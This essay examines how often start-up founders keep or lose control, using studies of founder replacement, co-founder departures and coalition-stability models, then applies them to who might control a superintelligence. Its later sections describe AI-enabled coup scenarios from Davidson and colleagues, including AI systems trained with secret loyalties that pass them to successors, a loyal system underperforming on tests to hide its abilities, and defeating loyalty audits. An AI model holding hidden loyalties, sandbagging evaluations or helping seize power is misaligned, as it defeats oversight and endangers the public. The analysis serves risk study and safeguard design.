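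Founding teams can end up in three positions. An outsider can take over from the founders, as Sculley did at Apple. One founder can outlast the others, as Musk has at xAI. Or several founders can keep sharing control, as they have so far at Anthropic. The counts are easy to misread because most of them group the last two cases together as "the founder is still in charge". If the company had a superintelligence, it would matter a great deal whether one founder or several controlled it.

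### Founders who lose the top job

*The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. In the fourth year, 40% still had the job, and fewer than 25% led their companies' initial public offerings.

He also wrote that four out of five entrepreneurs are forced to step down, which probably means 80% of those who stepped down, not 80% of all founders. In a 2012 talk, *When Founders are Replaced*, he said more clearly that boards had initiated 73% of the replacements. If 80% of the departures in the earlier sample were forced, investors and boards had pushed out about 48% of the founders by year four.

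The pace in the talk was slightly slower than in the 2008 article. Half of the founders had lost the post after a little more than four years, and 52% had lost it by the time their companies raised a third round of funding.

#### Success as a cause

Success, like failure, raises a founder's risk of being replaced by the board. Wasserman (2003) studied 202 internet companies and estimated that the chance of replacement rose sharply when a company finished developing its product, and again with each round of outside funding.

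Once the product exists, the company has to sell it, support customers and run several departments, and a technical founder may never have done any of this. A funding round brings in investors who have money at stake and often a board seat, so they have a reason to replace the founder and some power to do it. In the 2012 talk, Wasserman added that a founder who has just succeeded is the least ready to hear that it's time to leave.

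If this pattern carried over, a founder would be at high risk of being replaced just after the company finished building a superintelligence. But the system could presumably handle sales and management itself, which would remove the usual argument for bringing in someone more experienced.

#### The odds of controlling a listed company

*Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms That Go Public?* (Broughman and Fried, 2020) examines 652 companies that went public, drawn from a dataset of more than 18,000 start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1990 and 2012. A founder was chief executive at 41% of these companies when they listed and at 21% three years later. Of the 131 founders who were no longer running a listed company, about 70 had led companies that had left the stock market through a sale, bankruptcy or for some other reason, so boards did not cause all of the decline.

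Broughman and Fried also used a stricter definition of control that required a founder to be chief executive and the founders together to hold at least 30% of the votes. About 7% of the companies met it at listing and 2.5% three years later. A founder accepting venture capital for the first time had a 0.4% chance of eventually holding that much control over a listed company for three years, mainly because most start-ups never list.

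### Wealth or control

Wasserman thinks many founders face a choice between being "rich" and being "king". They start out short of money, skills and contacts, and the people who can supply these usually want shares or a say in decisions. A founder who accepts their terms tends to build a more valuable company but may lose control of it.

*The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) describes how Lew Cirne lost control of Wily Technology, the software company he founded in 1997. Within two years he had hired experienced executives, raised two large funding rounds and given investors three of the five board seats. The board then replaced him with a professional chief executive, who sold the company for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could never have achieved that himself, but he regretted losing the job. At his next company, New Relic, he had no co-founders, funded the company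 himself for as long as he could and kept control of the board.

From the beginning, the founder of Steria, an information technology company, resisted taking on co-founders, refused outside capital and would not grant shares to potential employees. He stayed chief executive, but the company grew much more slowly.

Wasserman recommends that founders who want to stay in control choose businesses that need little capital and for which they already have the skills and contacts. Frontier AI is close to the opposite, as OpenAI's other founders learned in 2017, when Musk wanted control in return for his money.

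#### The study of 6,130 companies

Wasserman tested the trade-off on 6,130 private American technology and life-sciences companies that answered a survey between 2005 and 2012. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held more than half of the board seats. A founder was still chief executive at 49% of the companies, but insiders had a board majority at only 21%.

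He then compared these scores with each company's pre-money valuation, the share price in its latest funding round multiplied by the number of shares that existed before the round. The paper reports that each point of founder control reduced the valuation by 17.1% when he compared the same companies over time, and by 22.0% when he compared all the companies with one another.

These percentages seem slightly too high. The model estimates changes in the natural logarithm of the valuation, and its coefficients are −0.158 and −0.199. A coefficient of −0.158 means a fall of

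1 − e^(−0.158) = 14.6%

The 17.1% figure is the corresponding rise when a founder gives up a point of control. By the same calculation, the 22.0% fall should be 18.0%. The gap is still large. A company whose founders kept both the top job and the board would be worth about 27% less than one whose founders gave up both, or 33% less using the comparison across all companies.

Wasserman found no clear gap in companies up to two years old, but a significant one from the third year onwards. It was about as large in capital-intensive industries as in others. His earlier study of 460 start-ups also found that companies still run by their founders were worth less on average, according to Fortune's *The case for having a founder run the business* (2013).

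#### Which causes which

Giving up control might make a company more valuable, but a company that is becoming more valuable might also attract investors who then take control. Wasserman says his tests don't assume either direction of causation. Comparing a company with its own past removes the effect of anything permanent, like the founder's talent, but not the effect of a change in its fortunes. For example, if customers suddenly start buying a start-up's product, investors might offer a high price for shares and ask for a board seat as part of the deal. The valuation would then rise as the founders lost control, even if the new director contributed nothing.

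This is a weakness because the valuation comes from a funding round, which is also when investors usually get their board seats. The survey's response rate was also only 10% to 20% each year. The study measures the value of the whole company, so it doesn't show whether founders who gave up control personally became richer.

In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2017) found that 15% of the 11,929 venture-backed companies they studied had replaced at least one founder. Almost 40% of the replaced founders seemed to have stayed on in another role. In a simple comparison, companies that had replaced a founder did worse than the rest, perhaps because investors replace founders when a company is already in trouble.

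Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on noncompete agreements to study the effects of replacing founders. The changes were unrelated to whether any particular start-up was struggling. Where the agreements became easier to enforce, experienced executives found it harder to move, and investors replaced fewer founders. The replacements that depended on these legal changes raised the chance of a listing or a good sale, and helped more when the founder left the company completely.

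This is better evidence that replacement can cause success, but it depends on noncompete laws affecting start-ups only by making founders easier or harder to replace. They also affect how easily a start-up can hire engineers, which could matter as much.

Other research is more mixed. Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish start-ups. Those that replaced their founders were much more likely to fail, but the survivors grew considerably faster.

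Researchers have also studied founders who died unexpectedly, because nobody chose the timing of those losses. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026) found that employees became more likely to leave after a founder's death, especially at older and larger start-ups. Choi, Goldschlag and Haltiwanger found that companies were more likely to fail after losing a founder than after losing an early employee. Danny Kim, who has studied such deaths, told Knowledge at Wharton that investors shouldn't treat firing founders as "an automatic lever to help the companies".

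These results can all be right, because a founder's death doesn't provide a successor, while a board that replaces a founder normally has someone in mind. Replacing a founder probably often helps a venture-backed company if a good successor is available, but the benefit is probably smaller than the 15% to 18% gap in valuations.

### Founders who keep the job

Founders remain chief executive far more often in counts of the most successful companies than in Wasserman's. Fortune (2015) reported a study by the investment firm Atomico in which 133 technology companies, or 85% of those that had reached a billion-dollar valuation, still had a founder as chief executive. Among those less than about four years old, 27 of 28 did. SaaStr's *The Trend Continues* found that 88% of 65 large business-software companies went public under a founder, including every major one that went public in 2024 and 2025.

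Most of the disagreement with Wasserman probably comes from differences in which founders were counted. He started with young companies and recorded what happened to their founders. Atomico started with companies that had already succeeded, which left out founders who kept control and ruined their companies. Many of its companies were also too young for a board to have lost patience with the founder. Bias may also contribute, since investors who publish such figures often want founders to like them, and SaaStr picked its own list of companies.

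#### After the listing

Founders stay in office longer after a listing at companies with super-voting shares. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) compared 79 venture-backed companies that gave insiders super-voting shares with 158 similar companies that didn't. All had listed between 2002 and 2020.

| | With super-voting shares | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive at listing was a founder | 89% | 42% |
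| Median time in the job after listing | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Lost the job through a sale, liquidation or delisting by July 2025 | 16% | 32% |
| Resigned or replaced by the board by July 2025 | 38% | 39% |

The chief executives with extra votes lasted longer because fewer of their companies were sold. They were about as likely as the others to resign or be replaced, including after poor results. Across both groups, the yearly chance of a change of chief executive was around 18% after a very bad year for the share price and 5% after a very good one.

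But super-voting shares gave only 11 of the 79 chief executives a majority of the votes at listing. On average, the chief executives held about a quarter. The study is therefore good evidence about founders with some extra votes, but weak evidence about those as secure as Zuckerberg or Musk.

A founder can also keep a lot of power after ceasing to be chief executive. When the ride-hailing company Lyft listed in 2019, its two founders had about 48% of the votes between them. Four years later one of them, Logan Green, handed the chief executive's job to an outsider and became chair. Aran and colleagues would count this as a succession, but other researchers count a founder who becomes chair as still in the leadership. Cremers and colleagues found founders still in leadership roles at nearly 88% of founder-run dual-class companies eight years after listing, partly because they included founders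 who had become chair and founders whose company had been sold in the meantime.

#### Whether investors have become friendlier

Fortune's 2015 article described founders stepping aside as the old custom, which suggests that investors had already become more tolerant of founders staying in charge. AI founders seem to get particularly good terms. Carta, whose software start-ups use to track who owns their shares, found in its *Founder Ownership Report 2026* that the median AI founding team still owned 27.3% of its company after the Series B (usually the second large funding round), compared with 21.8% for other teams.

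Founders still usually lose control over time. Ewens and Malenko found that founders control a typical start-up's board at first, an independent director later holds the deciding vote, and venture capitalists eventually take control. Carta reports that the median founding team owns only 16.1% of the company by the Series C. Ownership and board seats are only indirect evidence of how often investors remove founders. A direct test would compare removal rates at similar companies before and after 2020.

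### Co-founders who leave

The best recent data on how often co-founders separate also come from Carta. Its *Dynamic duos* reports that among start-ups founded between 2016 and 2021, 25% to 35% of two-founder teams had separated within five years. Among those founded from 2016 to 2018, more than 40% had separated within eight years. Most pairs therefore stay together for at least five years.

Walker (2026), in *Cofounder Breakup Rates May Be Slightly Declining*, looked at 18,920 two-founder start-ups that had raised outside money. Of those that began in 2017, 25.6% had lost a founder by year four. Departures peaked around 2020 to 2022 and seem to have fallen slightly since. He infers that about a quarter of founders leave before their four-year vesting ends, but the 25.6% is a share of companies. If each of those companies lost one of its two founders, only about an eighth of founders left.

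Walker (2025), in *Cofounder Departure Rates by Year After Founding*, counted 22,352 individual founders in teams of two or three. Of those who started in early 2017, 17.1% had left within three years, compared with nearly a quarter of those who started in late 2021.

A company with more founders has more people who might leave. If each of n founders has a chance p of leaving, and they decide independently, the chance of losing at least one is

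1 − (1 − p)^n

If each founder independently has a 17% chance of leaving, the chance that at least one leaves is 31% for a pair and 73% for a group of seven, the size of Anthropic's. But founders don't decide independently. A quarrel can drive out several at once, and a fast-rising valuation gives all of them a reason to stay.

The counts also miss some disputes because, as Walker points out, a bad enough quarrel can destroy the company. Such failures may be common. In *The Founder's Dilemmas* (2012), a longer recording of his talk, Wasserman cited an old survey in which venture capitalists blamed 65% of failures on problems between people, including founders, managers and directors.

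He also found that more than half of the teams in his data were friends or relatives who had never worked together, and that these teams were the quickest to lose a founder. Robin Chase and her co-founder at the car-sharing company Zipcar, who met through their children's day care, agreed to split the shares equally. Chase then worked full-time on the company for a year and a half while her partner kept her other job. Three former colleagues at Ockham Technologies planned for this problem by agreeing how the split would change if one of them worked part-time, and on what terms they could buy back his shares if he never joined.

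### What the counts can't separate

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserman, 212 start-ups | Whether the founder is still chief executive | Whether the other founders keep any power |
| Wasserman, 6,130 companies | A founder as chief executive, and insiders' share of the board | Whether one founder or several are in control |
| Broughman and Fried | A founder as chief executive, and the founders' combined votes | How the votes divide among the founders |
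| Atomico's count | Companies a founder still leads | Co-founders who have left |
| Carta | Founders who leave | Who runs the company afterwards |

Wasserman's and Carta's figures together still don't show how often one founder ends up in charge after the other leaves. Suppose, using round numbers close to theirs, that after about five years, outsiders have taken over as chief executive at 50 of 100 two-founder companies, and 30 of the 100 have lost a co-founder. If all 30 departures happened at companies that outsiders now run, both founders remain at all 50 founder-run companies. If all 30 happened at founder-run companies, a single founder is in charge at 30 and both remain at only 20. The number of companies where one founder has outlasted the other and is in charge could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 30.

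Two founders who stay may not share control equally either. In 2025 the median two-founder team on Carta split its shares 51 to 49, which gives one founder a bare majority if every share has one vote. After a typical seed round, the two would own about 28% and 27%. Together they could outvote everyone else, but if they disagreed, the investors and employees could decide between them.

### Which companies get counted

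Most of these studies cover companies with venture capital, which most companies never raise. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* cites earlier research finding that venture-backed companies replace their founders much more often than companies without strong outside investors. Wasserman's figures would therefore be a poor guide to a family software business, but they are a better guide to AI start-ups, which take outside money.

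Well-known disputes are even less typical. Much of the evidence on how Facebook and OpenAI treated their founders exists because somebody sued, and people rarely spend years in court over a small company. When a founder quietly sells out to a partner and the business later closes, their emails usually stay private. The famous cases exaggerate how often co-founders fight, and perhaps also how often one of them wins. In Wasserman's data, the usual winner was an outsider the board had hired.

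A company that builds a superintelligence will almost certainly be one of the most valuable in the world, and founders of such companies usually keep the top job. The founder of an average start-up has a roughly even chance of losing it within four or five years, but it would be a mistake to apply those odds to Altman, Musk or Dario Amodei.

AI companies provide very little data. Of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, only xAI is down to a single founder. If these three were a random sample from a large population of AI companies, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion that ends up with one founder would run from about 1% to 91%. The sample isn't random, because quarrels and loyalties among the same few people shaped all three companies. The oldest is only about a decade old, and none has yet had to decide who should control a superintelligence.

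## Whether company struggles or coups are the closer precedent

Nearly all the founders described so far fought under company law, and most of those who lost kept their wealth and freedom. People who lose a fight over a government often lose one or both. A struggle over a superintelligence might begin like a founder dispute and end like a coup, so it matters which features of each would carry over.

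### How AI could make coups easier

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Davidson and colleagues, but mature democracies rarely have one. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse.

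If AI systems loyal to one leader replaced these people, nobody would be left to refuse. A president might openly insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis there might be no time to settle what they should do if he gave an illegal order. The head of an AI company could tell its systems to train their successors to serve him secretly, and each generation could pass this loyalty on until some of the systems controlled weapons. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to hack the military's robots or build robots of their own.

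Ordinary coups depend heavily on what soldiers believe about each other. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that most soldiers mainly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and hope nobody contradicts them. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know they are the majority. Davidson thought a coup using military AI could also succeed if 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

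He admitted that there is little precedent for a company seizing power. A fruit company once helped arrange a coup in a "banana republic", but he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over its own country. An arms manufacturer would need soldiers to use its weapons, and it would have to conspire with other manufacturers because armies buy from more than one. AI could remove both obstacles if the weapons were autonomous and one company's systems designed most of them.

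A company has exclusive access to its best systems by default, but it would still find loyal systems harder to deploy than a president would. A president can demand them openly and claim a legal right to them, while a company has to hide any loyalty it builds into the systems it sells. Someone could discover that loyalty years later by running a new test on a stored copy. An army would also use hundreds of specialised systems, not copies of one model, and Davidson thinks making all of them secretly controllable might be too hard.

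### Why the company comes first

Someone would have to control a superintelligence before using it against a government. A company would probably have it first, and the company's leaders would already have a legal right to direct it, so they wouldn't have to seize a building or persuade a general. A founder who shut out the other founders might break a contract or a duty to shareholders, or might break no rule.

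Davidson and colleagues rely on this authority too. They expect that a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access to the best systems, perhaps by saying it would make him more productive, and that employees would struggle to stop him. In one of their scenarios, engineers want an AI system to follow ethical rules, but management argues this would make it less useful, so the company trains it to follow any legal instruction instead. The system can then help build secret loyalties into the next generation of AI systems, because doing so might not be illegal.

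The coup scenario assumes that someone already firmly controls the company. Founder disputes are evidence about how that person gained control and whether a co-founder or a board could have stopped them. The leaders of such a company could also gain enormous power without attempting a coup. Anyone who watched only for coups could miss the stage when control lawfully passed from seven people to one.

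The weakness of the company view is that the winners in its examples still needed other people. Zuckerberg needed engineers after diluting Saverin's stake, and Sculley needed managers after defeating Jobs.

### Courts, staff and a way out

| | Company founders | People fighting over a state | Founders whose AI can replace everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside enforcement | Courts, which both sides usually obey | None, unless another country intervenes | Possibly none |
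| Dependence on other people | Staff, investors and customers | Soldiers, officials and workers | Very little |
| Exit for losers | Another job or a rival company | Exile, if they are lucky | Only if the winner allows it |
| Cost of losing | A job, influence and some money | Often prison or death | Anything from a rich retirement to death |
| Reversibility | Days to years | A counter-coup, a revolt or the ruler's death | Perhaps none |

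Outside enforcement distinguishes company struggles from coups less than it seems to. A board vote has a definite result that a court can confirm, while a coup succeeds when enough people think it has. But a board also needs people to act on its vote. When OpenAI's staff signed their letter in 2023, many of them were probably watching what their colleagues did, much as soldiers do in Singh's account of coups.

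Company law may also be restraining AI founders less than it used to. Whitehead and Nash (2026) argued in *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era* that the share structures of SpaceX and Anthropic were removing the kind of check that Nvidia's board had on Huang. Nvidia took Huang back a week later, so even that check was weaker than they thought. They also reported that some states were exploring legal forms for organisations run by AI agents with no human oversight. A court could still issue orders to such an organisation, but there might be no employee to receive them.

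Dependence on other people has limited both founders and dictators. On AXRP, Davidson described a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. Dictators try to protect themselves by appointing loyal people, which makes their governments worse. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, note that dictators do this even for jobs that require competence. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner would be both loyal and competent, so its owner wouldn't have to choose. Neither companies nor coups are much of a guide to what people do without that trade-off.

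Company fights are much safer because the losers have a way out. Founders can accept resigning if they expect to be comfortable afterwards, and the winner can let them go as long as whatever they do next is tolerable. Musk could start xAI because OpenAI had no means of stopping him. If a departing founder knew how to build a second superintelligence or break into the first one, the person who kept control might not let them leave.

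The cost of losing affects whether people fight in a less obvious way. Suppose a founder values sharing control at 1 and having sole control at 1.2, and would win a surprise fight 70% of the time. If losing is worth 0.8, because the loser leaves with money and friends, a fight is worth

0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.08

Fighting is then worth more than sharing, so the founder fights. If losing is worth nothing, however, fighting is worth only 0.84 and sharing is worth 1, so the founder would rather share. But that assumes the others won't attack. If they attack with probability q and the founder then loses everything, waiting is worth 1 − q, and attacking is better once q is above 16%.

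Founders of ordinary companies might fight often because losing is bearable. Founders with a superintelligence might be more reluctant to start a fight, but a fairly small suspicion could push even a decent person into attacking first. The numbers are invented, but judging by them, a long record of getting along, like that of Anthropic's founders, seems to be useful evidence only if the trust survives much higher stakes.

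Losing a struggle over superintelligent AI might also be permanent. Altman, Mullenweg and Huang could return because they and their supporters kept their money, contacts and freedom. Coups are harder to undo, but dictators still lose allies, grow old and die. Davidson and colleagues argue that someone who took power with AI could replace even the allies who had helped, and could stay in power indefinitely by leaving AI systems to keep pursuing the same goals.

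Political purges are a third possible precedent, because they narrow a group that already holds power. The Soviet Politburo had seven full members in mid-1924, a few months after Lenin died. By the end of 1940, only Stalin was alive. He had Zinoviev, Kamenev, Bukharin and Rykov executed, Tomsky killed himself when prosecutors began investigating him, and a Soviet agent murdered Trotsky in Mexico. Stalin started without a majority, but built one over several years through temporary alliances and his control of party appointments. Seven people who look evenly matched when they take control may not stay that way, especially if one of them decides who works with the AI system.

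### Which groups are stable without courts

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, worked out when a ruling group would hold together if nothing outside it enforced its agreements. They published a later version in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. The basic model has four assumptions:

- Each member has a fixed amount of power.
- Members who together have more than half of the group's power can expel the rest permanently.
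- Those who stay divide the benefits in proportion to their power, so everyone prefers a smaller group as long as they are in it.
- Nobody can make a binding promise, and everyone can predict what the others will do next.

So nobody will join a plot if they would be removed next. A group is therefore stable when every smaller group within it that is strong enough to take over would then remove some of its own members.

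#### From one member to seven

Suppose the members are nearly equal, but one always has slightly more power than another.

| Members | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is nobody to expel | Stable |
| 2 | The slightly stronger member has more than half the power and expels the other | Shrinks to 1 |
| 3 | Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be next, and so refuses | Stable |
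| 4 | Three expel one, and know that a group of three will last | Shrinks to 3 |
| 5 | Three expel two | Shrinks to 3 |
| 6 | The strongest three have slightly more than half the power and expel the other three | Shrinks to 3 |
| 7 | It takes at least four to expel anyone, but groups of four, five and six all shrink to three, so some of the plotters would lose their own places and refuse to join | Stable |

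The same reasoning gives the larger sizes. If a group of k is stable, any group of k + 1 to 2k members will shrink, because k of them can take over and stay together. In a group of 2k + 1, k members are not a majority. The next stable size after k is therefore 2k + 1, so the stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31.

A three-person junta holds together because no member can trust another enough to join in betraying the third. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

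#### Exactly equal votes

The result changes if members have exactly equal votes rather than nearly equal ones. Neither member of a pair then has a majority, so a pair is stable. A group of three shrinks, because two members can safely expel the third. A group of four is stable, because it would take three people to expel anyone and one of those three would be next. The stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and a group of seven shrinks to four.

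Anthropic's founders have one vote each in Founder LLC, whose special share expires if fewer than three of them remain. If a simple majority could expel members at will, that minimum would change the stable sizes again, to 3, 6 and 12, and six of the seven founders would expel one. Under the model, the number who remain could therefore be seven, six or four, depending on details that readers of a charter would barely notice. The model's reasoning about trust seems much more useful than its exact numbers.

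#### Unequal power

Someone with more than half the power can expel everyone else, but someone with slightly less than half can be in danger of being expelled. Suppose four founders have 45, 23, 18 and 14 units of power. The other three have 55 between them, which is enough to expel the strongest. They can trust one another afterwards because none of them has more power than the other two combined. The strongest founder can't save himself by offering two of them a better deal, because he would have more than half the power in any group of three and could then expel both.

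If he had only 20 units, he would keep his place, because the three weakest members would then have 20, 18 and 14 units and would expel the founder with 23. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly found that a ruling group sometimes leaves out its most powerful members. In this model, a founder should want either more than half the power or little enough that the others don't fear him. The majority stake Musk demanded in OpenAI would have protected him from expulsion, but that demand was also what alarmed Brockman and Sutskever.

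#### What a court changes

A charter can make expulsion harder. If members have nearly equal power and expelling someone takes more than a fraction a of the total, the next stable size after k is the smallest whole number greater than k/a. Under a two-thirds rule, the first five stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. If the charter forbids expulsion and a court enforces it, a group of any size is stable.

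Courts can also help the plotters. A group of seven nearly equal members holds together because any four who expelled the other three couldn't trust each other afterwards. If those four could sign a contract never to expel one another, and a court would enforce it, they could safely expel the other three. Delaware courts do enforce voting agreements between shareholders. Founders who want to stay together therefore need a charter that protects every member's place and overrides private deals.

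A superintelligence might enforce agreements between founders, as a court does. Seven founders could set it up to protect all of them, or four could secretly have it guarantee a pact against the other three.

The model leaves out friendship, conscience and uncertainty. Real conspirators may be unable to predict who would be removed next, and some would take the risk. The model also doesn't explain why most of OpenAI's founders have left, since hardly any were expelled. xAI fits better, because from the start Musk had the power to remove the other founders, though several had ordinary reasons for leaving.

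### One ruler or several

None of this matters much if one person would use a superintelligence as well as a group would. Some writers on AI safety think one secure ruler might even be less dangerous than several rivals. On this view, rulers have mostly been cruel because they feared being overthrown, wanted something their subjects had, or listened to advisers who lied to them. A person with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Most people wish others at least a little good, so in that position they might become kinder with time.

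The opposing argument is that people have usually suffered more when their rulers were less accountable. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians reasonably well while treating the Congolese horrifically. He wanted the Congolese to collect rubber, and a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need people for that. But such a ruler would also have no practical reason to look after them. He could impose his religion or politics on everyone, and he might prefer an AI system that agreed with him to one that told him the truth.

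Both sides would prefer that nobody build an obedient superintelligence, or that any superintelligence serve human values in general, and both think competition between several powerful people could be very bad. They disagree mostly about whether a person with nothing to fear becomes better or worse, which history can't settle because no ruler has ever been secure enough to test it.

A small group would be safer than one person if its members couldn't gain anything by fighting. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any given founder would be a truly terrible ruler. If one founder chosen at random rules alone, the risk is 5%. If seven founders decide by majority and stay together, the risk is about 1 in 5,000, because at least four of them would have to be terrible. But if the group collapses and the most ruthless member always wins, the risk rises to 30%, the chance that at least one of the seven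 is terrible.

Under these assumptions, seven people are safer than one only if the chance of such a collapse is below about one in six. If the winner of a collapse were random instead, the group would never be riskier than one person, because the risk would be 5% even after a collapse. The comparison therefore depends on how stable the group is and who tends to win, and founder disputes provide some evidence on both.

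People also disagree about whether it matters that these rulers would come from business. Ruthless people often do well in competitive companies, so a founder would probably be a worse ruler than a person chosen at random. But people also gain power by seeming trustworthy, and founders who have worked together for years know each other much better than voters know a president. OpenAI's history offers some support for this, since Brockman and Sutskever saw the danger in Musk's terms in 2017, years before any of it was public. But such knowledge is less useful if nobody can act on it, as Sutskever found when he helped to dismiss Altman.

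### When company rules stop mattering

Both precedents could apply, at different stages. Company rules would decide who is in the group that first controls a superintelligence. Once that group no longer needs courts, staff or investors, struggles for control would resemble coups.

Suppose five founders have equal rights under a charter that says none of them can be expelled. As long as courts enforce it, the five can stay together indefinitely. Then their AI system becomes able to earn its own money, do all the company's work and resist anyone who tries to enforce a court order. If the five are nearly equal in power, the coalition model now predicts that three of them will expel the other two. The group becomes unstable because the charter can no longer be enforced, not because the founders' characters have changed.

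This makes the hybrid view more plausible than either precedent alone, but I expect the shift from company struggle to coup to be less tidy than that view suggests, because the founders can see it coming. The two who expect to lose have a reason to act while courts still work. They could sue, leave, or try to win over a third founder and get the board to dismiss the others. Their opponents have a reason to do the same to them. A fight conducted only through votes and employment contracts could therefore have the stakes of a coup, well before the system is powerful enough to make a coup possible. The 2017 argument at OpenAI was partly like this, though nobody there had anything close to AGI.

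The members' relative power could also change at that point, because access to the system and its computers would matter more than votes. A founder with one vote in seven who controlled all the computers might be able to expel the others, and an engineer like Mei might turn out to belong to the group. Company rules would still have influenced the result, because they determine who gets the jobs that give this access.

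Safeguards might also prevent this change. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies train AI systems to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert secret loyalties, log how insiders use the systems, and adopt security that holds even against senior executives. A company could go further and have its superintelligence accept major instructions only from a valid majority of the board, and refuse to change that rule without everyone's consent. The charter would then still work after courts had lost the power to enforce it.

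Founders would have to agree to this early, while each still needed the others and nobody knew who would come out ahead. They would also have to trust that the system worked as described. If one founder's team had trained the system and had access to the tests for secret loyalties, that team could teach it to pass them. Davidson told AXRP that, for this reason, companies should keep the people who shape a system's behaviour away from the code that checks it.

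Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy opportunity. That seems even more likely of founders, who usually started a company to build something. Modest obstacles could therefore stop a founder who was merely tempted to seize power, even if they wouldn't stop a determined one.

### Whether a government would step in first

Perhaps no group of founders would get this far. A government that learned of a superintelligence would have strong reasons to take control of it, by force if necessary. Davidson and colleagues mention that, by April 2025, a US congressional commission had already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. The Trump administration's part in Huang's return to Nvidia also suggests that officials are willing to get involved in deciding who runs an important technology company.

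I find this objection fairly strong if a company's progress is slow and visible, but weaker if it is fast or hidden. When Davidson and colleagues wrote their report, companies did not have to disclose publicly what their internal systems could do. A secretly loyal system could also deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it. Officials might then learn about a superintelligence only after it had become hard to take away.

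The objection also doesn't show that control would be shared more widely. If a government took over the company, the group in charge might consist of a president, a few officials and whichever founders they needed. A president would face fewer technical obstacles than a chief executive, because he could openly demand that the system obey him. The president might still not end up in control. In another of the report's scenarios, the US government puts a scientist in charge of a single national AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems loyal to him, secretly makes the military's new weapons loyal to him too, and eventually surrounds the White House with robots.

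A company might be easier for a government to seize if AI replaced its staff. In 2023, anyone who took over OpenAI by force would have needed hundreds of researchers to keep working for them. If AI systems did the research, officials might need only the computers and the right passwords.

A government could instead leave the company independent and enforce the founders' agreement. It could send in independent auditors, require several people to approve any change to whom the system obeys, and protect employees who report violations. Davidson and colleagues prefer more oversight of this kind, and advise governments not to merge AI projects into one unless necessary to reduce other risks. With this oversight, founders would keep protection similar to what courts give them now.

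Officials would still need someone to tell them when to act, most likely a co-founder who is about to lose the struggle for control. That co-founder would understand the system, know what the others were planning and have little reason left to keep quiet.
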